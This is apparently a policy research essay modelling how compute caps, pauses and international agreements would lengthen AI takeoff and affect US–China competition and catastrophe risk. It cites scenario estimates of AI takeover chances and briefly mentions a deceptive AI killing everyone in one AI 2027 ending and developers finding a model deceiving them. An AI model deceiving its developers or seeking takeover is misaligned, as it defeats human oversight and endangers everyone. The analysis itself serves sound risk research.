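Nobody knows how many years of progress at recent rates separate the Automated Coder from top-expert-dominating AI, so those years can't be converted directly into a takeoff period. If the gap is three years of such progress, Forethought's results suggest a roughly 60 percent chance that takeoff would last a year or less; if it is ten, the chance is only about 20 percent. Forethought's starting point is also probably somewhat beyond the Automated Coder.

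The AI Futures Project forecasts the length of takeoff more directly. It estimates 18 months at full speed, which Gan uses as his baseline, but its model also produces much longer takeoffs. A fast takeoff usually needs research taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. When this happens, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, even with no help from better coding or more compute. Only 38 percent of the simulations published in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* meet this condition. With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, each doubling would instead take 20 percent longer than the last. The condition is a narrower test than r > 1 because it counts only improvements in research taste. Takeoff can still be fairly quick in simulations that fail it, since compute keeps growing in the full model.

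Lifland's simulations gave a 26 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three. The takeoff period would be shorter, because it ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which is well below superintelligence as defined here. Lifland then raised the two chances to 30 and 60 percent based on his own judgment, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because developers with a lot of AI labour could shift to research that needs less compute.

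In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters also gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. In a quarter of cases, he imposed a minimum of six months to allow for delays the model might not include. The project thinks takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely if the model included the automation of hardware research.

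It is unclear how far to trust these distributions. In February 2026, METR pointed out that the AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether it gets progressively easier to extend the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. METR's own model has eight parameters, but it leaves out research taste, so METR does not use it to forecast what happens after AI has automated research.

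METR's criticism concerns when takeoff starts, not how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. There is no such cross-check for the length of takeoff, which depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and that he expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year.

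### Why only the length affects the total delay

For a policy that changes only the amount of research compute, Gan's model does not require a separate estimate of returns. Dividing both sides of Gan's equation by research productivity gives

dF / φ(F) = (xK)^ε · dt

Adding up the left side from F = 0 to F = 1 gives W, the total amount of research that takeoff requires. W is larger when discoveries are harder to make. A slowed developer has to do the same amount of research as a full-speed developer, but with less compute or after a pause.

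We can calculate W from the length of a full-speed takeoff. If a developer with the usual research share finishes in 18 months, we know how much research it did and can work out how long a slower developer would need to do the same amount. As with the pause formula, the shape of φ no longer matters once we know the full-speed length. A given cap or early pause delays the finish by the same number of months whether or not research becomes more productive during takeoff.

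Forethought's equation can take the same form. If capability rises by an equal amount with every doubling of software, progress on fixed compute speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Gan's baseline, in which productivity rises tenfold, therefore corresponds to r above 1.

Returns to research change where the extra months fall. The table compares three cases that all take 18 months at full speed. In all three, a research share of 7.7 percent delays the finish by 12 months, and a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder delays it by 5.2 months.

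| Research productivity during takeoff | Upper half of the range at full speed | Change under a 7.7 percent share | Change after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold (baseline) | 2.9 months | +0.9 months | −0.8 months |
| Stays constant | 6.8 months | +2.4 months | −2.0 months |
| Falls to a tenth | 11.7 months | +5.3 months | −3.9 months |

A cap on the research share adds the least time with highly capable AI when that time is already shortest. If returns to research are good, researchers would have less than three months with such AI at full speed, and the cap would add less than one month. If returns are poor, they would have nearly a year at full speed, and the cap would add several months.

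The result doesn't hold for rules that directly affect research productivity. A rule that lets developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research delays the finish by 7.6 months in the baseline. If productivity rose only threefold during the same 18 months, the delay would be 4.3 months.

### The number of months by takeoff length

The next table shows how long top-expert-dominating AI is delayed under Gan's equation for four takeoff lengths, with compute still doubling every six months and a research elasticity of one half.

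| Takeoff at full speed | Research share cut to 7.7 percent | 12-month pause at the Automated Coder | Research models at least nine months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 months | 10.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 9.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 18 months | 12.0 months | 5.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 36 months | 14.8 months | 2.0 months | 7.3 months |

As returns to research change, the delays from the cap and the pause move in opposite directions because the two policies take away different amounts of research. A cap slows all the developer's remaining research, so it causes a longer delay when more remains. A pause takes away one particular year of research, and the final delay is the time the developer needs to make up that year.

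In the three-month takeoff, compute grows by only about 40 percent, so a capped developer gets little help from new chips and needs 6.8 months instead of three. After a year's pause, a developer can cross the whole range in 1.6 months because its research capacity doubled during the pause. But a faster takeoff can't save more than the three months it would have lasted, so most of the year's delay remains.

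In a 36-month takeoff, the developer that pauses has time to recover. Its research capacity has grown eightfold by the end, so it can make up the lost year in a small fraction of a year. The capped developer also benefits from growth, but it has done less research than usual for three years, so it finishes almost 15 months late. Its delay can never reach 16.2 months, which is how long compute takes to grow enough to cancel the cut.

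A year's pause and a cap at 7.7 percent both delay the finish by about 8.2 months when takeoff would last 8.6 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project's estimate is well above that, at 18 months, so on that estimate the cap causes a longer delay than the pause. If takeoff would last less than 8.6 months, the pause causes the longer delay, but all the extra time comes at the Automated Coder level. In a three-month takeoff, for example, researchers would then go through the remaining levels in about half the usual time.

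A 12-month pause always uses a year of lead, even when it delays the finish by only two months. The cap uses no more lead than the delay it causes, so in a fast takeoff a developer could accept a much stricter cap without using more than a year of lead.

The delay from the rule on older models varies the least with takeoff length, from 7.0 to 7.6 months. If takeoff is very fast, nine-month-old models are far behind the frontier, and the developer has to do most of its research with models from before the Automated Coder. If takeoff is slow, the rule matters little until near the end, when progress becomes fast. In both cases, the delay is close to the nine-month age limit. This consistency is an advantage for a government that can't predict how long takeoff will last, provided that better models speed up research as much as Gan assumes.

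The estimate for the three-month takeoff is rougher than the others because it relies on a very steep path before the Automated Coder. That path implies that nine months before the milestone, the developer's models made research only a third as productive as they would at the milestone.

The table also becomes less reliable for very long takeoffs. Compute that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years and about a millionfold in ten, which manufacturers could hardly supply. If compute doubled once a year instead, a cap would delay a 36-month takeoff by 24 months, and a one-year pause by 4.7 months. A slow takeoff would probably come with slower growth in compute, so the long tail in the forecasts is a reason to expect a cap to add more time than the 16.2-month limit suggests.

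### The research elasticity

The research elasticity determines how much a cut in compute slows research. Little direct evidence supports Gan's value of one half, but two sets of estimates fall on either side of it.

According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.22. But they were considering how a person would work with less compute. A cut in Gan's research share also leaves less compute for training models and running AI researchers, so the elasticity for such a cut is probably higher.

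METR's ranges imply an exponent of 0.52 to 0.88 for compute in software research, though METR describes its inputs as educated guesses. Exponents from 0.25 to 1 cover most of the estimates from the two sources. The table shows how long a 7.7 percent research share would delay the finish across that range.

| Takeoff at full speed | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
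| 3 months | 1.7 months | 3.8 months | 8.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.1 months | 6.5 months | 11.4 months |
| 18 months | 7.5 months | 12.0 months | 15.2 months |
| 36 months | 11.3 months | 14.8 months | 16.1 months |

For a three-month takeoff, the highest elasticity gives almost five times as much delay as the lowest. For a 36-month takeoff, it gives less than 1.5 times as much, because the delay in every case approaches the same limit of 16.2 months.

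A higher elasticity means that research responds more strongly to compute. This makes a cap on compute more effective, but it makes a pause less effective, because the developer has more compute when the pause ends and research then speeds up more.

METR found that the balance between labour and compute had only a modest effect on when AI would automate research. It explains that both inputs grow quickly, so it hardly matters which one counts for more. The balance matters a great deal, however, in a slowdown where a government cuts research compute while AI labour keeps growing.

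### The growth of compute

When compute grows, a developer can gradually escape a fixed percentage cap and catch up after a pause. Slower growth therefore makes both policies more effective. These figures keep takeoff at 18 months and the elasticity at one half:

| Compute doubles every | Delay from a 7.7 percent share | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9.2 months | 3.8 months |
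| 6 months (baseline) | 12.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 8.7 months | 14.7 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 months | 16.9 months | 7.6 months |
| Never | 27.9 months | 12.0 months |

The third row assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate METR uses until 2029. METR expects slower growth after that, so a takeoff in the 2030s might respond more strongly to a cap than Gan's baseline suggests.

If compute doesn't grow at all, cutting the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent divides research speed by 2.55 at every capability level, so every stage takes 2.55 times as long. An 18-month takeoff would last 46 months, a three-month takeoff would last 7.6 months, and the delay would have no upper limit. Pausing for a year would cause a delay of exactly that length.

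Constant compute also improves how the extra time is distributed. In the baseline, most of the delay from a cap comes early, and the upper half gains less than a month. With constant compute, the upper half would take 11 months instead of 4.3, a gain of almost seven months.

The last row assumes that software alone could complete takeoff in 18 months. If research were no more productive than in Gan's baseline, a full-speed developer without growth in compute would need about 32 months, and a capped one 81. The conditions that make a cap so effective would slow AI considerably even without one.

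### Separate labour and compute

A model that separates AI labour from experiments could distinguish between policies that look the same in Gan's.

Forethought's equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI labour is proportional to software efficiency and to the compute that runs the AI researchers. Take 0.75 for λ and two thirds for α, the values used earlier for illustration, and keep an 18-month takeoff with compute doubling every six months. Now cut compute by a factor of 6.5, the same proportion as a cut from 50 to 7.7 percent:

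- If the cut applies to both AI researchers and experiments, the finish comes 14.2 months late.
- If it applies only to AI researchers, the finish comes 9.2 months late.
- If it applies only to experiments, the finish comes 4.5 months late.

A rule that limited experiments but let developers run as many AI researchers as they liked would thus lose more than two thirds of the delay, if labour can replace experiments as easily as this equation assumes. Developers could also use the freed compute to run more AI researchers, which would shorten the delay further.

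Labour may be a poorer substitute for experiments than it is in Forethought's equation. The AI Futures Project treats the two as slight complements, which means that having much more of one makes the other more valuable. METR gives the project's median value for the substitution parameter as −0.15, where zero would match Forethought's equation. Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight and AI labour then grows a hundredfold relative to experiment compute. Halving experiment compute would reduce the rate of useful experiments by 30 percent before that growth and by 37 percent after it.

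Late in takeoff, a limit on experiments would have more effect and a limit on AI researchers would have less. This would shift some of the added time towards high capability. The effect is moderate at −0.15, and METR notes that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the period it models. If labour and experiments were much stronger complements, as Epoch AI suspects, the shift could be large.

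In takeoff models based on effective compute, a developer with less training compute can't build as large a model, regardless of how good its research is. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to Forethought, so at that rate a 6.5-fold cut in training compute would set a developer back about ten months. The developer would keep its existing model, but it would have to wait for better software or more chips before a new training run could beat it. Progress would be faster during takeoff, so the same cut would then set it back fewer months.

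Gan's model doesn't represent this wait, because a cap there slows progress but never stops it. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run, partly to predict the effect of compute limits. In such a model, the first months of a cap might look more like a pause, followed by slower progress.

### The parameter that matters most

The length of takeoff at full speed matters most for the choice between a cap and an early pause. As that length increases from 3 to 36 months, the delay from the cap almost quadruples, while the delay from the pause falls by four fifths. Neither the elasticity nor any growth rate in the table changes both results by as much. The length is also the least certain of the three inputs, in large part because of returns to research.

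If takeoff lasts longer than about 18 months, the delay from a cap depends more on compute growth than on r. Doubling the length of takeoff from 18 to 36 months adds less than three months to the delay, while stopping compute growth during an 18-month takeoff adds almost 16. If a government knew only that takeoff would be slow, it would learn more about the effect of a cap from chip orders than from a better estimate of r.

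Developers could also measure the elasticity before takeoff begins, for instance by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress. This measurement would help most if takeoff were fast, because the elasticity affects the delay from a cap most in a three-month takeoff.

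## How much lead there is to spend

Gan's usual 12-month limit on delay comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped improving its AI. Yet the project puts the current American lead at only about 4 to 8 months. Both estimates can be right, because a rival that copies the leader slows down as it gets closer.

### Raw lead and catch-up time

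The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where its rival is now. Catch-up time is how many months the rival needs to reach a leader that has stopped. The two would be equal if the rival kept moving at its present speed. But as the rival catches up, it has less to copy and must rely more on its own research.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the rival's speed as a + δG. Here a is the speed of the rival's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader stops, each small step dG takes the rival dG / (a + δG) months. Adding up the steps from the initial gap G₀ down to zero gives

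catch-up time = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

If the rival was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the raw lead is the gap divided by the rival's initial speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Let c be the share of that initial speed that comes from copying. The formula then simplifies to

catch-up time / raw lead = −ln(1 − c) / c

The ratio of catch-up time to the initial gap is close to 1 for a rival that copies almost nothing, and 2 for one that gets 80 percent of its progress from copying. If the second rival starts six months behind, it closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. By then it is moving at 45 percent of its original speed, so it needs another six months to close the rest.

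We can also use the formula to calculate how much copying the AI Futures Project's estimates require. For a catch-up time of 12 months, copying must supply 58 percent of China's progress if the raw lead is eight months, 80 percent if it is six, and 94 percent if it is four. In the main calibration, Gan assumes a six-month lead and also lets the rival's research speed up over time. Under these assumptions, copying supplies 81 percent of the rival's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The rival's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7 percent of its compute.

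Nobody has measured these shares. They are what would have to be true for the project's two estimates to fit together.

### Evidence from late 2026

Estimates of the raw US lead over China vary widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four months behind. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged "by several months or more".

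The gap between US and Chinese models may be about to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). But *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) had reported in October that the difference in performance was about 3 percent, the smallest on record. A percentage is hard to convert into months, because two models can score similarly on an easy benchmark and still be far apart on harder work.

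The AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months is in the middle of these estimates. The table uses the formula above to convert different raw leads into catch-up times.

| Raw lead | Half of progress copied | 80 percent copied | 94 percent copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 5.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months | 18.0 months |
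| 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months | 26.9 months |

A year is a reasonable central estimate, but the recent evidence doesn't establish it. If the Asia Society is right about the raw lead, China could catch up with a paused leader in about nine months or less, even if it copies nearly everything.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes distillation and espionage, but also smuggled chips.

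Estimates of how long a Chinese developer would take to catch up should group smuggled chips with homegrown research. The developer can keep using chips it already has after American progress stops, whereas distillation can't take it much beyond the best American model it can access.

The evidence on compute favours the United States more clearly. Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

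Huawei's share understates China's compute, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres. In Gan's model, if the own research of a rival six months behind were worth 4 percent of the leader's compute instead of 1.7 percent, the rival would catch up in about 10 months instead of 12. A rival that had half the leader's compute and copied nothing would need only six months.

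### Distillation, theft and better security

In Gan's equation, copying closes the same fraction of the gap each month. This is a fair description of distillation and of how ideas spread through publications or staff who change jobs. But a rival that steals the leader's best model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) closes the whole gap at once, so its catch-up time drops to zero.

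If a rival stole the leader's model, the leader would still have more compute to develop its successors. In Gan's calibration, a rival with an equally capable model does research at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. If the leader had paused and found out about the theft, it could resume and pull ahead again.

A slowdown could make theft less damaging. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. If the companies slowed capabilities work but improved security as fast as they could, they might have a larger lead over China when they reached superhuman AI.

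Suppose adequate security takes two years to build, starting when the Automated Coder arrives, and a rival can steal any model finished before the security is ready. At full speed, the leader would complete top-expert-dominating AI at month 18, and the rival could steal it. With a research share of 7.7 percent, the leader's best model at month 24 would reach only about 0.38 on Gan's capability scale. The rival could steal that model but would have to do most of the remaining research itself.

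Slower American progress also gives Chinese developers weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is one reason the AI Futures Project thinks limits on American companies would slow China too.

Gan estimates how much various restrictions on the rival would lengthen a 12-month catch-up time:

- Halving the rate of copying would lengthen it to 14.9 months.
- Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months.
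- Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might do, would lengthen it to 13.3 months.

These changes differ in size, so the list doesn't show that security is more effective than chip controls. When catch-up time is twice the raw lead, cutting copying by 10 percent and cutting the rival's own research by 10 percent each add about 0.6 months. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because it may be easier to prevent than other ways of getting American capabilities.

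If security improves but the rival stays only six months behind, it would mean that the rival's own research was stronger than it seemed and that the leader had less time for a slowdown.

### How slowly the leader can go

If the leader slows down without stopping, the rival can still copy its new work but can't overtake it by copying. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the rival's own research advances at speed a, the gap moves towards (v − a) / δ. The gap never closes completely as long as v is at least a.

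In Gan's calibration, the leader can always stay ahead if it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research. The leader usually spends 50 percent of its compute on this research, and matching the rival's own research takes 1.7 percent of that amount. A stronger rival would raise the minimum. If matching the rival took 4 percent of the leader's usual research compute, the minimum would be 2 percent of the leader's total compute, and if it took 25 percent, the minimum would be 12.5 percent.

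Below the minimum, the rival can overtake the leader. With a research share of 0.5 percent, the leader would fall behind after about 20 months. At 0.85 percent, the rival would catch up at month 46.9, just as the leader finished.

A 12-month limit on how much of its lead a developer can use is therefore too strict if the developer only caps research. With a 5 percent research share, it finishes 15 months late but stays ahead throughout, because slowing down also slows a rival that depends on copying. The limit does apply to a complete stop, because the rival then overtakes the leader after 12 months.

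A leader can stay ahead and still have little time to spare. With a 5 percent share, the leader's catch-up time falls to 4.5 months at its lowest point. With a 0.85 percent share, it falls to almost zero, leaving the leader no time to deal with a dangerous model or a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

In Gan's calibration, a leader that paused for 36 months would be overtaken temporarily but still finish first, at month 39.6. The rival would have nothing left to copy once it passed the leader, while the leader would restart with 64 times its original compute. Finishing first would matter little, though, if the rival could do something irreversible while it was ahead.

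### Results with a racing rival

Gan also calculates global risk, the chance that AI from either country causes a catastrophe during takeoff. The rival starts six months behind, goes at full speed throughout and learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate.

The main results make the strong assumption that whichever country reaches top-expert-dominating AI first ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. The last column of the table drops this assumption, so the rival's danger continues until the rival reaches that level too.

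| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the rival's AI | Global risk if the rival's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month all-inference pause | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% research share, 25% safety share | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% safety share taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
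| Older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The pause with safety works well because it comes at the Automated Coder stage, when the models are least dangerous. The leader learns about safety at more than twice its usual rate for a year, then extends its lead over the rival again. An all-inference pause, in which the leader learns much less about safety, lowers global risk only to 71 percent.

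The monthly risk ceiling makes things worse. Without a rival, it would lower the risk from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent. But the ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, when its models are very capable, and the rival uses that time to catch up. The world then has two highly capable AI programmes, and the rival's has had far less safety research. The rival's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percent.

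A rule that only older models may assist with AI research has the same flaw. Both policies add time at high capability, which helps when there is only one developer. If a rival is close behind, it can use the added time to reach high capability before the leader has finished. The AI Futures Project acknowledges part of this problem, saying that more time at lower capability levels may be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

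Gan's result is about one particular risk limit, which ignores the risk from the rival's AI. A government that counted the risk from both countries might let its own companies speed up as the rival got closer. The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing the risk limit if China accelerates.

Global risk is higher if the danger doesn't end when the first country completes its takeoff. The rival then completes its own takeoff with much less safety knowledge, and global risk is 94 percent even after the leader's 12-month pause. The leader can lower this risk by helping the rival with safety. Global risk after the pause would be 62 percent if the rival learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, or 47 percent if the rival kept its slower research but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

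Under this assumption, global risk is also lower when the leader moves very slowly. It is 67 percent with a research share of 0.85 percent and a safety share of 25 percent, compared with 86 percent at a 5 percent research share. The rival has less to copy, takes longer to finish and has more time to learn about safety.

The benefit of a pause also depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff at full speed lasted 36 months instead of 18, and the first to finish still ended the danger, the best 12-month pause would begin at about month 15 and lower global risk from 87 to 49 percent.

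### Competing developers in one country

A company that pauses alone can't count on its country's full lead. An American developer that paused for a year might stay ahead of China, but other American developers could overtake it well before the year was over.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose a research share. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three developers, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. As a result, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they chose a speed together.

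| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If one developer alone adopted the 0.06 percent share, the other two would cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. The restrained developer would also lose most of its chance at the prize, giving it a strong reason to speed up again.

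These numbers don't show why real companies race, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that developers in the model would pick a 50 percent research share. The benefit of a common rule also depends on how dangerous AI is. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Even if it led every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, they would put all the rest into capability research, and risk would fall only to about 54 percent. The model exaggerates this response because its developers earn nothing from customers during takeoff. Real companies need that revenue and would probably continue to use some compute to serve customers.

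The common rule would be too slow for a country with a foreign rival. Its research share of 0.06 percent is far below the 0.86 percent minimum, and the rival would take the lead after about 14 months. Among constant research shares that keep the lead, Gan finds that 2.5 percent does best. With the usual safety share, it leaves a global risk of 57 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

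Developers could also remove the incentive to race by publishing every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But foreign developers could read the findings too, so the developers' own country would give up much of its lead.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has an ending in which the United States uses some of its lead for safety. The government combines the leading American AI projects and gives their compute to OpenBrain, a fictional company. Outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company switches to a design that preserves its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. In the other ending, the United States keeps racing and a deceptive AI eventually kills everyone.

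Combining the projects ends the race among American companies and gives the leader more compute to offset the slowdown. In Gan's equation, a developer that doubled its compute could halve its research share without losing speed. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast of what such a merger would achieve, and real companies would probably resist merging.

### The case for keeping the lead

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities and they used that time for alignment. He did not predict that a slowdown would give them that much time.

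The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. In Gan's calibration, the leader could gain somewhat more by slowing down without stopping. A 5 percent research share delays the finish by 15 months, and a 0.85 percent share delays it by 29. But a two-year delay would leave the leader with very little time to spare, and would be possible only if China's own research were as weak as Gan assumes.

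Amodei wants to protect the US lead over China while using some of it to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The Chinese government responded with hostility.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a slowdown would give China the advantage. A few months earlier, in a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic itself had argued that democracies must stay ahead so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for AI, and that the main task was to "avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei still holds much of this view, and wrote in November that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

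The strongest argument for keeping the lead is that nobody knows how large it is. Recent estimates range from two to nine months, and a government might discover that it had slowed down for too long only when a Chinese developer caught up. Using the lead early would also leave less time to stop later if developers found that a much more capable model was deceiving them. And if China finished first after doing less safety research, the slowdown could have increased both the risk of losing control of AI and the power of an authoritarian government.

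But keeping the lead helps only if the leader can control what it builds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. In Gan's baseline, a leader that keeps its whole lead and races to the end faces an 80 percent global risk, most of it from its own AI. If AI is much less dangerous than that, a slowdown can remove less risk, and the case for keeping the lead is stronger.

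The argument is strong against a two-year pause, or against a ceiling that slows the leader just as its rival is catching up. It is weaker against a pause of a few months at the Automated Coder milestone, especially if the developer uses the time for safety research and better security.

The AI Futures Project says the United States could deal with this uncertainty by speeding up again if China were about to take the lead. For that to work, the government would need to know how capable China's unreleased models were, and American developers would need to be able to resume quickly. If China needed 12 months to catch up, and it took three months to detect its progress and another month to restart American research, the United States could safely pause for only about eight months.

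## Slowdowns that the rival joins

A country that pauses alone loses its lead to its rival, after about 12 months in Gan's calibration. If the rival pauses too, the gap between them stays the same, and the pause can last as long as both countries keep to it.

Gan estimates how longer pauses would change global risk. In his example, both countries stop capability research when the leader reaches the Automated Coder, continue safety research, and later return to full speed. The last column follows from his pause formula.

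| Length of the mutual pause | Global risk | Leader's takeoff after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 18 months |
| 12 months | 27% | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 7% | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 3.6 months |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 1.9 months |

Whether the rival joins hardly matters in the first year, because a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers global risk to 29 percent. An agreement is valuable because it makes a second and third year of pause possible.

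These results assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. The benefit also shrinks if takeoff is slow. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, global risk is 26 percent after a two-year pause and 10 percent after a three-year one.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a mutual slowdown is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" and puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive.

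*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Data centre owners and chipmakers declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. New training stops in the meantime, but companies can keep running the models they have.

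In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, research restarts in 2030 under four principles: slow down when safety requires it, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries reach the frontier, and keep progress reversible. When AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, the countries pause. They spend the next five years working on alignment with a very large workforce of expert-level AIs. Regulators then allow a careful move towards superintelligence in 2040, though the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved.

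The baseline for measuring the deal's slowdown is the scenario's full-speed path, where the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030 and makes AI software research five times as fast as today. Top-expert-dominating AI follows late that year, with research 250 times as fast, and superintelligence in early 2031, with research 10,000 times as fast. Plan A interrupts this feedback loop by steering developers towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms, on the reasoning that a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

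Plan A slows the growth of effective compute by holding back software efficiency, while letting physical compute grow. The world's stock of AI compute would grow about fivefold a year until 2033, and by roughly 25 to 100 percent a year after that. By 2035 the stock would be about a thousand times as large as in 2030. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so if training runs grew at the same rate as the stock, five years under Plan A would bring about as much progress as three years at the recent rate.

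Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even with this slowdown, economic output could roughly double every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by 2036–37.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal shouldn't last fifty years, mainly because he worries it would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also have hidden some chips. Alexander estimates that inspectors could miss 1.5 percent of chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI possible on ever smaller machines, until inspectors could no longer find them all.

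### Plans that spend the lead or race

The scenario also describes other plans the United States might follow. Eli Lifland estimated the consequences of each, assuming the country attempts it from early 2029. He measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that could take over the world, rather than to top-expert-dominating AI. The last column shows the range of estimates from five of the authors. Hamamoto reproduces these figures but states takeover risk as the chance of avoiding a takeover.

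| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified deal with China | 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the larger lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and export controls, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
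| D | Developers race, with at least 1 percent of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. In his estimates, the risk depends on more than the amount of time gained. Plan C provides only about a month more than Plan D but lowers the chance of takeover by 15 percentage points, so most of that reduction must come from how developers use their time and resources. Plan A provides four and a half years more than Plan C+ and lowers the chance by 27 points.

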